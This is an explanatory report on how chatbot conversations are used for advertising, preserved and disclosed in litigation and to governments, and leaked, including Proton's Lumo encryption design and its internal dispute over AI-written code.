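British courts do not have to follow these rulings, but guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, is similar. The regulator treats an inference about someone's health as special category data if the company can make it with reasonable certainty, or if the company sets out to make it and treats the person differently as a result.

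### The companies' assurances and their critics

The companies defend themselves on three grounds. They do not sell chats, they give users controls, and they keep advertising away from sensitive subjects.

All five companies in the study promise in some form not to sell data, and Christakis accepts that these promises are genuine. But the promises don't cover the contractors and suppliers who handle chats for the companies. The law limits what these contractors and suppliers can do with the data, but users generally can't find out who they are. The promises also don't rule out profiling, since OpenAI and Meta can earn money from a chat without selling it.

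OpenAI also shares some data to advertise itself. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that in April 2026 the company turned on marketing cookies for free users, which let it send cookie identifiers and email addresses to advertising partners. It can then show those users ads for ChatGPT on services such as Instagram. OpenAI said it does not share chats this way, and users can turn the setting off under Marketing Privacy. The company describes the practice as sharing "a bit of information" and says privacy laws dictate how its policy must describe it. California's law, for example, can treat an exchange of data as a sale even without payment.

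The controls take some effort to use, and earlier evidence showed that people rarely change a default. Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer quoted by Digiday, worries that users will feel they have to pay to avoid advertisements. Digiday cites an estimate that about 35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users, or roughly 4%, had Plus or Pro subscriptions. OpenAI offers free users a version without advertisements, but it has fewer messages and lacks some features, such as image generation. This partly answers Westbrook's objection, although people who rely heavily on the free version would miss those messages most.

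Excluding sensitive subjects requires software that can recognise them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI's New Business Model*, doubts that a language model can do this reliably across billions of personal questions. ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025. If one in a thousand revealed serious hardship and the software recognised 99% of those, it would still miss 180,000 such messages a week. Not all of these would lead to an advertisement, because many users pay for an ad-free plan or live where OpenAI has not introduced advertising. The exclusion can reduce the number of advertisements prompted by sensitive messages, but it cannot prevent them all.

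Christakis's main proposal, Sealed Mode, would rely less on promises. Companies would offer a clearly marked space for sensitive conversations, which they would store only briefly and not use for training or advertising. Technical barriers would keep most staff from reading them. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes AI requests on servers designed not to retain them, suggests that this is technically possible. But people don't always know that a conversation will become sensitive. Christakis gives the example of a space for health and wellbeing. Someone who opens a chat to plan a budget might not think to use that space before explaining what went wrong with their finances.

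Some of the harms that critics fear have not been documented. The NYU center worries that advertising revenue will distort a chatbot's answers. OpenAI says it runs advertising on separate systems and that advertisers cannot influence what ChatGPT writes, and the center cites no case in which they did. People also fear that a lender or an insurer will use a private chat against them. No company discussed here says it gives chats to lenders or insurers, and OpenAI's rules for advertisers prohibit it.

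These assurances describe current policy, which can change. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that Google had "no plans whatsoever" for advertisements in Gemini, but that does not commit the company to keeping them out. OpenAI revised its advertising policy seven times between March and November 2026. Most of the revisions added detail or new rules, but the one in April opened many conversations about medical, legal and financial advice to advertising. If a user told ChatGPT about a debt in March, before that change, OpenAI still holds the chat under the new rules unless the user has deleted it.

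## How chatbot conversations reach courts, police and strangers

Deleting a chat doesn't always remove it. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to keep every ChatGPT conversation that it would otherwise have erased, including those that users had deleted. The order was part of a copyright lawsuit that didn't involve those users. As long as a readable copy of a chat exists, courts, police and hackers can reach it, whether or not a company uses it for advertising.

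### Deleted chats in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission, and other publishers later joined. One question was how often ChatGPT repeated their articles to users. People who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be more likely to delete the chat, so the surviving chats could understate the copying.

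The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or businesses whose agreements with OpenAI rule out storage. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days, but Law360 reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, kept the order in force in June.

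OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025 under a deal described in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Of the four countries in Proton's survey, only the United States is affected. In October OpenAI wrote that the remaining data dated from April to September 2025, that only a small legal and security team could open it, and that it would not be given to The Times "at this time". OpenAI may therefore still have a chat about debt that an American deleted in July 2025.

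In a motion for sanctions filed on 9 July 2026, the publishers alleged that OpenAI kept deleting chats despite the order, including about 5% of those chosen as evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false", according to *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). If the publishers are right, some users who deleted their chats got more privacy than the order allowed.

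### Twenty million conversations

The larger dispute became whether OpenAI had to hand chats to the other side's lawyers, which is more intrusive than storing them. OpenAI says in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that The Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, then provisionally accepted a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered to search this sample itself and hand over only the chats relevant to the publishers' claims. On 7 November 2025, Wang instead ordered it to produce the whole sample, and on 2 December refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026.

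Wang reasoned that even chats without the publishers' text could help decide whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that Wang thought protected users well enough: a sample of 20 million chats instead of tens of billions, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting how the lawyers could use the material. Stein added that ChatGPT users have a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phone calls the government has wiretapped, because users give their words to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI keeps them in the normal course of business.

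On 15 December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions, about a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a more readable version on 22 January. Only the publishers' outside lawyers and the consultants they hire may see the chats.

If the sample was drawn from 20 billion conversations, each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection, so someone who held 100 conversations in those two years had about a 10% chance of having at least one included (1 − 0.999^100). If it was drawn from 50 billion, the chance was about 4%.

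Gizmodo's *The New York Times OpenAI Legal Fight Is Getting Mean* reports that the Times replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI would anonymise the chats. That claim is too strong, since reporters identified a woman from AOL search records that didn't include her name. But the danger to any one person looks small, because the chats went to a limited group of lawyers and experts whom a judge can punish for misusing them, whereas AOL published its data.

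PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief in which OpenAI says its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions in the sample, or about one in every 830,000 conversations. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample because they say its deletions and substitutions skewed it.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The publishers' motion describes two collections, of 78 million and 10 million, from which OpenAI had already removed identifying details for its own tests. It had assembled the larger one by June 2023, before anyone sued. Other chatbot companies have faced similar demands. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says Anthropic agreed to produce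 five million conversations in a separate case.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the central question of fair use was still undecided on 2 November 2026.

### How often governments ask for chats

Police and prosecutors usually want one person's chats, with the name attached. OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of the requests they receive. Content requests, typically search warrants, cover what the user and the chatbot wrote, while non-content requests, such as subpoenas, cover details like a name, email address or payment record. In an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, the companies may disclose data without a warrant or subpoena.

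| Company and period | Content requests | Non-content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 57 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 224 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | 620 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 20 | 0 |

According to OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data*, the company disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests in the second half of 2025, affecting 84 accounts. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly one user in 9.5 million. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists two content requests in the same period, covering eight accounts, and the company provided data for both.

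American law lets companies report national security demands only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 affected accounts for those six months. Even if the number was 249 and every demand produced chats, about one user in 2.4 million would have been affected.

The risk is growing quickly from this low base. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports nearly twice as many content requests for 2026 as for the previous six months, and eleven times as many as for late 2024. ChatGPT's user base also grew over that period, but not elevenfold, so investigators have evidently learned that they can request this content.

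OpenAI also sends material to the authorities without a government request. American law requires companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material when they find it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse that passes such material to police. That is more than 800 reports for every government request for content.

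The counts exclude chats that investigators take from a suspect's phone or computer, which they can do without involving the chatbot company. They also exclude private lawsuits. OpenAI (2026) has published instructions for lawyers who want user data in civil cases, and says it will notify users before disclosing anything where that is legally possible and appropriate. But in an American civil case, a lawyer can usually demand relevant documents directly from the opposing party, including chats saved in that person's account. If the user with the hidden £14,000 debt were American and later divorced, their spouse's lawyer might ask for the conversation to show when the user knew about the debt.

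### Privilege in the 2026 rulings

Chats had begun to appear in criminal cases by 2025. That October, federal prosecutors in California charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire, and cited his ChatGPT history, including a question about whether a person is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire. The man pleaded not guilty. The same month, Forbes reported what it believed to be the first known federal warrant for an OpenAI user's data, in an investigation of child abuse websites. The prompts that led agents to seek the data were harmless, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a Star Trek character.

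Bradley Heppner's case tested whether a user can keep such records out of court. A grand jury indicted Heppner, a financial executive, in October 2025 on charges of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he pleaded not guilty. FBI agents searching his home seized about 31 documents recording conversations with Claude. Heppner, who already knew he was under investigation, had used Claude to work through possible defences and then shared the results with his lawyers.

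Heppner claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. Rakoff (2026) rejected the claim in *United States v. Heppner* for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' messages and to disclose them to third parties, including in litigation. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice from a lawyer, since his lawyers had not told him to use it, though Rakoff thought this was a closer question. Heppner had also typed in information from his lawyers, and the judge held that this waived any privilege the information had.

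The reasoning about training is weaker than the rest because Rakoff relied on the February 2025 version of the policy, from before Anthropic began training on consumer chats by default. The company's right to disclose chats in a dispute did not depend on that change.

Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff rejected that argument too, because his lawyers had neither prepared the documents nor asked for them. Within weeks, two other federal courts applied the same doctrine to protect chatbot use by people representing themselves. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided in Michigan on 10 February 2026, the court held that a plaintiff had not lost protection by using AI. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* quotes the court's view that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", so typing into one does not disclose anything to an opponent.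 In *Morgan v. V2X*, decided in Colorado on 30 March, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell followed *Warner*. National Law Review explains that Braswell distinguished *Heppner* because it was a criminal case and a person without a lawyer is both the client and the advocate.

These rulings conflict less than they seem to. A person gives up attorney-client privilege by telling almost any outsider, but generally gives up work product protection only by telling an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will find out. Rakoff wrote in *Heppner* that Claude might have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists non-public AI tools and companies with different privacy policies among the questions *Heppner* leaves open.

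Work product protection doesn't help most of the people in Proton's 66%. It covers preparation for a lawsuit, and people who chat about depression or a failing marriage usually aren't preparing for one.

### Telling a doctor and telling a chatbot

The law protects what people say within certain relationships. If an American tells a psychotherapist that they have stopped taking their antidepressants, a federal court generally cannot make the therapist disclose it, because the Supreme Court recognised a psychotherapist privilege in *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996. If they type the same thing into ChatGPT, it becomes an ordinary company record that a court can order OpenAI or the user to produce.

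Privilege keeps information out of court, while confidentiality is a duty not to reveal or misuse it anywhere else. Information can be confidential without being privileged. English doctors owe their patients confidentiality, but a judge can order them to testify about what a patient said, because English law reserves full privilege for legal advice and litigation. German doctors can generally refuse to testify, and French doctors who reveal a patient's secrets commit a crime. In the United States, the main federal health privacy law covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, but generally not companies that offer chatbots to the public.

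Courts justify these protections by their results. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Jaffee* that patients would not speak openly to a therapist if their words could later appear in court, and that treatment would suffer. Much the same could be true of someone who asks a chatbot for help because they can't afford a therapist. Rakoff answered that privilege requires a "trusting human relationship" with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and, unlike a chatbot, can face professional discipline for breaking them.

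Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and warn that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose the privilege. Their objection is strongest for people who, like that defendant, use AI to talk to their lawyer. It is harder to apply to someone who consults a chatbot instead of a professional, because no protected relationship exists.

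### Altman's proposal

In June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting Wang's preservation order, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that society needed something like "AI privilege" and that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. In July he told the podcaster Theo Von that a court could make OpenAI hand over a user's most sensitive conversations, and called this "very screwed up". In September OpenAI announced that it was lobbying policymakers for this kind of legal protection.

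Judges have so far shown little support for a legal privilege for AI chats. Perkins Coie concludes that courts are applying existing rules to AI without expanding or narrowing them, and Rakoff cited an article titled *Against an AI Privilege*. A privilege for therapy-like or medical chats would probably need legislation, which would have to define which chats qualify and when the police could still see them.

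Both OpenAI and its users would gain from the change. A broad privilege would have given the company a stronger argument against handing over the 20 million conversations that the publishers wanted as evidence against it. Privilege alone would not address Auphan's complaint, because it restricts courts, not companies. To treat chatbots fully like doctors, legislators would also have to impose a duty of confidentiality. Doctors may not let advertisers target patients based on what they said in the consulting room, and a chatbot company under the same duty would have trouble selling advertisements based on personal chats.

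### Shared links and leaks

Strangers have read far more identifiable chats through mistakes than courts have ordered companies to release. At the end of July 2025, the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, some about mental health, relationships and abuse. Users had created a link, usually to send the chat to someone they knew, and then ticked a box that made it "discoverable". The links did not include the user's name, but some chats contained names or other identifying details.

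OpenAI withdrew the option within a day and asked search engines to remove the pages. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called the feature a short-lived experiment that gave people too many chances to share things by accident. 404 Media reported in August that a researcher had already copied nearly 100,000 of the conversations, and removing the pages from search results doesn't delete those copies.

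Grok exposed more conversations and gave users less warning. Forbes reported in August 2025 that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Pressing Grok's share button published the chat on a web page that search engines could read, and users saw no notice of this.

Conversations have also leaked without users sharing them. In October 2025 the security site Cybernews reported that the developer of two AI companion apps, Chattee and GiMe, had left a server open to anyone who found its address. The server held 43 million messages and more than 600,000 images and videos from over 400,000 users, and much of this material was sexual. The developer closed the server after Cybernews contacted it.

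Early in 2026, 404 Media reported that a researcher had been able to read about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI. The app passes users' questions to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google but stores its own copy of the conversations, in a database that its developer had misconfigured. The developer fixed the fault within hours of hearing about it. People who use such an app have to trust both the company behind the model and a smaller one they may never have heard of. The fault affected far more people than OpenAI's disclosures to governments, which covered 84 accounts in half a year, but the researcher may have been the only one to read the exposed messages.

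In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with more than 6 million users, had been deliberately copying everything its users typed into ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots, along with the answers. The extension's makers had added this feature in a July 2025 update and switched it on by default, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension. According to their privacy policy, they shared browsing data with an affiliated data broker, which used it to produce marketing insights. Those users' chats could therefore reach the surveillance economy even if the chatbot company never used them for advertising.

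## Proton's own AI products and its interest in the finding

Proton markets Lumo as a chatbot that keeps no readable copy of a chat that a court or hacker could obtain. Lumo's design supports that claim for saved chats, but Proton's servers still have to read each message to answer it.

### Lumo's current version

Proton launched Lumo in July 2025. Lumo 2.0 followed on 30 June 2026 and added a memory feature, image generation and better web search (IT Security Guru, 2026). By then, according to Proton, more than 10 million people had started using Lumo. It has a free version and a $12.99-a-month Plus plan.

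According to Proton's *Lumo privacy* page, Lumo's text models in November 2026 were Proton's adaptations of Qwen 3.5, GLM 5.3 and Apertus 1.5, and it used two other models for images. Qwen comes from Alibaba and GLM from Z.ai, both Chinese companies, and Apertus comes from Swiss universities. Anyone can download and run these models. Proton runs them on servers it controls in Europe, so a question to Lumo does not go to Alibaba or Z.ai.

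Lumo users give up some quality. TechRadar's *Proton makes its Lumo privacy-first ChatGPT alternative a lot more powerful* reports that Lumo 2.0's stronger model scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 59 and 60 at the time. The previous version of Lumo had scored 15, so the gap had narrowed considerably.

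Proton also promises not to log when users chat or from which IP address. It says it does not train on chats, and the only exception it lists is anonymised feedback on answers from Apertus, which users can choose to send to Proton and the universities. Web search, which is off by default, probably exposes some search terms to an outside search engine, which needs them to return results. Proton says it chose its search engines partly for their privacy.

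### How Lumo handles a message

Suppose the user with the hidden £14,000 debt asks Lumo which bill they can safely miss. Proton describes the process in detail, and the main steps are these:

1. The user's device creates a temporary key and encrypts the message with it.
2. The device encrypts the temporary key with a public key that Lumo's server has published. Only the server has the private key that can reverse this.
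3. The device sends both items to Proton over the kind of encrypted connection that nearly all websites use. Proton's other machines forward them but can't read them.
4. Lumo's server recovers the temporary key, decrypts the message and gives the model the plain text.
5. The server encrypts the answer with the same temporary key, sends it back and discards the request.
6. The user's device decrypts the answer. It then encrypts the question and answer again, with keys that only the user's password can unlock, and sends them to Proton for storage.

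The last step is zero-access encryption. Proton stores the saved chat but does not have the password needed to open it. If a judge ordered Proton to preserve and hand over saved chats, as Wang ordered OpenAI to do, the lawyers would receive scrambled text, as would a hacker who copied Proton's database.

The weak point is step 4, when the message is in plain text on a machine Proton controls. In theory, homomorphic encryption could avoid this by letting a model calculate an answer while the text stays encrypted. But Proton says experiments with it have taken more than a day to produce a reply.

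End-to-end encrypted email has no such step. When one Proton Mail customer writes to another, the sender's device encrypts the message with the recipient's public key. Proton carries the message but can't read it, because only the recipient can decrypt it. With Lumo, Proton's server is the recipient. A Lumo chat is more like an email sent from Gmail to a Proton Mail customer, which reaches Proton in readable form. Proton encrypts that email on arrival so that Proton can't read it later.

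Zero-access encryption protects a Lumo chat only while nobody is using it. The server keeps nothing between requests, so the user's device has to send the whole conversation with every new message. If the user comes back a month later to ask about another bill, the server again has the messages about the lost job and the hidden debt in plain text. The same must apply to any saved memories that Lumo uses in an answer.

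In its technical description, Proton acknowledges that Lumo does not meet the usual definition of end-to-end encryption and calls its method "user-to-Lumo encryption" instead. Its marketing is less careful. On the product page *AI that keeps your conversations private*, Proton writes that "not even Proton can read" users' chats. This is true only of saved chats, and Proton explains in the page's next paragraph that its server temporarily decrypts each message.

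Before a chat is saved, users depend on Proton's promise to discard it. TechRadar makes the same distinction and adds that Proton has kept its promises in the past. One partial exception came in 2021, when a Swiss legal order made Proton record the IP address of a French climate activist who used Proton Mail, although the company did not log such addresses by default. Encryption protected the contents of the activist's emails. Proton could technically carry out a similar order to copy one person's Lumo messages as they arrived, though the law might not allow such an order.

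### Alternatives that require less trust

A model that runs on the user's own computer sends nothing to a company, so the user doesn't have to rely on a company's promise to delete data. But larger models need more memory. If each parameter (an internal number that training adjusts) takes up half a byte, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes, which many laptops have, and a model with 700 billion needs about 350 gigabytes. People who want the best answers therefore still have to use someone else's servers.

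Some companies design servers so that outsiders can check part of how they work. The processor encrypts the computer's memory, so even an administrator with full access to the machine sees only scrambled data. The processor also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, a process called attestation. Before sending anything, the user's device can check that the fingerprint matches software that independent experts have inspected. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes a business service of this kind. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, says it cannot train on customers' messages because it never has them in readable form.

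A user asked Proton to adopt this approach in *Implement TEE-Based Confidential Computing for Lumo Inference*, a request on its feedback forum. The user objected that Proton had presented homomorphic encryption as the only alternative to its own design, when a direct competitor already offered protected hardware. The objection is fair. Proton is right that homomorphic encryption is too slow, but this doesn't explain why it hasn't used attestation. Protected hardware also has weaknesses: users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers with physical access to servers have extracted secrets from some of these chips.

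Proton argues that people can verify Lumo because its code is open source. Published code lets experts check how the app encrypts saved chats, but it can't prove that Proton's servers run that code or that nobody has switched on logging. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their models, called Lumo the least open "open" assistant it had ever listed. That verdict appears to concern Lumo's first version, and Proton now names the models it uses.

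The table compares who could read a message under each design.

| Design | While the message is being answered or delivered | In storage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | The company | The company |
| Lumo | Proton, if it broke or changed its policy | Only the user |
| Server with protected hardware and attestation | Nobody else, if the hardware works as designed | Depends on the service |
| Model on the user's device | Only someone with access to the device | Only someone with access to the device |
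| End-to-end encrypted email | Only the sender and recipient | Only the sender and recipient |

If Proton keeps its promises, Lumo supplies nothing to the surveillance economy, even without attestation. Attestation matters most to people who fear that Proton might be dishonest, hacked or under legal pressure.

### AI Paper Trail

*Was KI-Systeme über euch wissen* (Chris, 2026), published on the German technology site ifun.de on 18 August 2026, describes AI Paper Trail, a tool Proton had released. Users upload their exported ChatGPT or Claude history, and the tool reports what it can infer about their work, relationships, habits and interests. It also gives them an "AI Exposure Score" and estimates what their data is worth to advertisers.

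In *AI Paper Trail shows the privacy cost of talking to AI*, Pogorelec (2026) tested the tool on a personal ChatGPT history. It analysed the 200 most recent prompts and found 47 pieces of personal information, mostly about location, interests and technology, with some about finances and relationships. It gave an exposure score of 58 out of 100 and an advertising value of $185. Pogorelec was struck by how much the tool had pieced together from questions that did not seem sensitive, but warned that its inferences were not necessarily facts, since someone who researches a town may not live there.

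TechRadar's *I tried Proton's AI Paper Trail tool*, published the day after the survey, describes a more alarming result. The tool rated the reviewer, Silvia Iacovcich, "easy" to profile and put the reviewer's advertising value at four figures, at least five times Pogorelec's. The detail in the profile shocked Iacovcich.

The dollar values deserve the most doubt. Pogorelec gives no period for the $185, so it could be the value of a year's advertising or a lifetime's. Either way, it is far more than OpenAI was earning from advertising, which was at most a dollar a year for each weekly user. Nobody has offered Pogorelec $185 for the history, though the tool may be estimating what many advertisers together would pay for a complete profile.

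The profile is better evidence because it shows that a language model can turn a few hundred ordinary prompts into a description of a person, much as the ETH Zurich researchers found with Reddit comments. But Proton's model generated the profile, so the report can't show users what OpenAI or Anthropic has inferred about them, or whether either company has tried.

To use AI Paper Trail, people also have to give a company their chatbot prompts, which is what the tool warns them about. The analysis runs on Lumo rather than on the user's device, so Proton's servers have to read the prompts. Proton says it deletes the upload after the analysis and does not store it on Lumo's servers. One reader of ifun.de commented that Proton would then know everything, and called this clever. Nothing suggests that Proton keeps the files, but the user again depends on its promise. An exported file can contain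 years of conversations, and it is unclear whether the browser uploads only the 200 prompts. Running the analysis on the user's device would avoid the problem, but it would require a smaller model and probably produce a worse report.

### From the tool to the warning

The tool, the survey and Auphan's warning appeared within about three months. In August, AI Paper Trail let individuals see how much they had revealed. On 24 September, the survey reported how many people had revealed something sensitive. In November, Auphan used that figure to support a claim about the whole industry. At each stage, Proton had a product to offer people who were worried. Chris wrote at the outset that Proton also meant the tool to advertise Lumo.

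The survey provided evidence for a sales argument that Proton had already been making for about a year. In an essay apparently from the late summer of 2025, the company argued that AI was "supercharging" surveillance capitalism and said it had built Lumo because people urgently needed a private alternative. Its announcement of Lumo 2.0 made much the same case, pointing to profiling and the arrival of advertisements in popular chatbots.

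None of this proves that Proton planned the three as one campaign, since a company with a strong view about privacy would naturally repeat it in its products, research and interviews. But the 66% figure that readers saw in November was the latest part of a long marketing effort. Two of the sites that covered it, ifun.de and TechRadar, also had a small commercial interest. Both tell readers that they may earn commission on purchases made through their links, which is common for technology sites.

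### The dispute over AI at Proton

Between the survey and the warning, Proton had to defend its own use of AI. On 26 October 2026, *Proton To 'Re-Interview' Staff About AI* (Cox, 2026) revealed a leaked email announcing that the company would re-interview employees about how they used AI. *Proton CEO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the interviews were due to run from 4 to 11 November and that, according to the email, the results could affect "continued employment". Yen had already interviewed more than 40 senior leaders.

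Three days later, 404 Media published Cox's longer investigation, which drew on eight current employees, one former employee, internal messages and recordings of meetings. At the end of August, an employee had urged Proton to spend at least a few days on penetration testing, in which security experts try to break into new software before its release. Yen called this "bullshit and loser thinking", insisted it was possible to be both fast and secure, and told staff to stop writing code by hand. Another employee replied that AI would not solve the company's problems because security was a low priority, according to Bot Mutiny's *Proton CEO Told Staff to Use AI More* (2026), a summary of the investigation.

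Bart Butler, Proton's chief technology officer, said in a meeting that AI had written 90% of the company's code in October. Several employees said much of this came from Claude, one of Lumo's competitors. Employees also described a culture of fear in which people hesitated to raise security concerns, though one stressed that engineers still tried to build securely.

The investigation also found a financial motive for the hurry. An internal document called Proton "an underperforming company" and warned that it would miss its target for annual subscription revenue because it was moving too slowly.

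Some customers were furious. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Proton users cancel subscriptions over CEO’s AI push*, reported that people were leaving, and others called on social media for Yen to resign. Werdmuller (2026), in *Proton is AI-pilled and calls caution "loser thinking"*, advised journalists to think twice before using Proton. These customers had chosen Proton because they expected it to be careful, so signs of haste were likely to hurt it more than they would hurt most software companies.

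### Proton's defence

Proton's spokesperson did not dispute 404 Media's reporting. The spokesperson said that some employees were unhappy with the company's direction or misunderstood it, that many were anxious, and that Proton had sometimes explained itself too bluntly or too slowly. The company promised to do better and to help staff retrain. On Reddit, it denied using AI as an excuse for layoffs. It said it was short of skilled people and still hiring, and that the interviews would show who needed more support.

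On 30 October Yen cancelled the interviews. *Proton's CEO Cancels AI 'Re-Interviews'* (Cox, 2026) describes a staff meeting at which Yen admitted to "a communication failure on my part" and said that nobody would lose their job because of AI. Yen also said that the interviews had unintentionally served their purpose, since employees were now talking and learning about AI, and that the push would continue. Butler told the same meeting that using AI effectively did not mean giving up on security or sound engineering. One employee said afterwards that performance reviews would instead cover what the interviews were meant to measure.

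On 1 November Proton published the internal memo that had set out its approach, *Proton's AI manifesto for software engineering* (Butler, 2026), which ICTjournal summarises. Butler accepts that some of the excitement about AI is hype but considers much of it real, and thinks that falling behind would threaten Proton's mission. Butler argues that engineers should see their job as supervising AI agents that write code, rather than writing it themselves. Proton should also redesign its whole development process around AI, since speeding up one step achieves little if work then waits at the next, and should commit money and staff to the change. Butler would keep humans involved because they have experience and judgement and are less likely to be misled by false or malicious data.

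The strongest part of this defence is that a privacy company has to compete. If Lumo is much worse than ChatGPT, most people will keep confiding in ChatGPT, and Proton will protect very few of them. AI can find security flaws as well as create them. But the case for adopting AI doesn't answer the employee who wanted a few days of testing, because a company can use AI to write code and still test it before release.

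### What the episode means for users' data

The investigation did not report that Proton had read anyone's chats, sold data or abandoned its no-logs policy. Bot Mutiny notes that the investigation also did not identify any vulnerability caused by AI-written code in Proton's products. Using Claude to write software does not send customers' messages to Anthropic unless an engineer pastes them in, and Proton can't read its customers' saved chats anyway.

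The 90% figure covers code written in October, not all the software Proton runs. Much of the encryption in its products is older, and outside experts have had years to examine it.

Privacy promises depend on software that works as intended. In 2018 Twitter discovered that a bug had been writing users' passwords to an internal log in readable form instead of scrambling them first. A similar bug on Lumo's server could record messages while they are briefly in plain text, and Proton would break its no-logs promise without knowing it. Penetration testing and careful review help to catch such errors. A bug in Lumo's app could be worse, because the app handles the password that protects every saved chat.

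Proton could reassure users by letting independent experts inspect Lumo's servers and publish what they find. It has already commissioned such audits of its VPN's no-logs policy. An audit covers only the period when the inspectors are there, so a company that changes its code quickly would need to repeat it often.

The investigation also leaves it unclear who could restrain Proton's management. Yen told staff that the board was closely monitoring the situation. The trustees of the Proton Foundation include Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Carissa Véliz, a philosopher who writes about privacy, but Yen is a trustee too. One employee told Cox that little could happen to Yen and that he held a majority of the shares. The claim about his shares seems to conflict with Proton's description of the foundation as its main shareholder.

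### Proton's interest in the 66%

Proton gains when people worry about ordinary chatbots. Lumo Plus costs about $156 a year when paid monthly. If alarm about privacy persuaded 100,000 people to subscribe, a number equal to 1% of those who have tried Lumo, Proton would earn about $15.6 million a year. The internal document suggests that Proton badly wanted such growth in the autumn of 2026.

Proton nevertheless invites people to confide in its own chatbot, Lumo, whose product page suggests discussing life plans and confidential work. The 66% is therefore both a warning about Proton's competitors and an estimate of the market for Lumo. The survey's question about training also suits Proton's commercial interest, because Lumo already offers the guarantee that about half of respondents said would make them more inclined to share.

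Proton's interest is a good reason to ask how it chose the topics, worded the questions and found its respondents, but it doesn't make the 66% figure wrong. Proton would have been glad to publish the figure whether it was accurate or inflated by a broad question, so the decision to publish is little evidence either way. Other surveys and records of real chats are better evidence, and they gave little sign that the figure was far too high. OpenAI and Meta have the opposite interest, since they earn more if people feel comfortable talking to their chatbots. If readers ignored everyone with something to gain, they would lose much of the available evidence on both sides.

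Proton's bias is easier to see in how it describes its competitors, where it exaggerates two real problems. It writes that many AI assistants share and sell users' data, but all five companies Christakis studied promise not to sell it. Its earlier essay says reporters found more than 100,000 ChatGPT conversations in Google's results in July 2025. Fast Company had found nearly 4,500, and the larger number seems to come from the later report about a researcher's copies.
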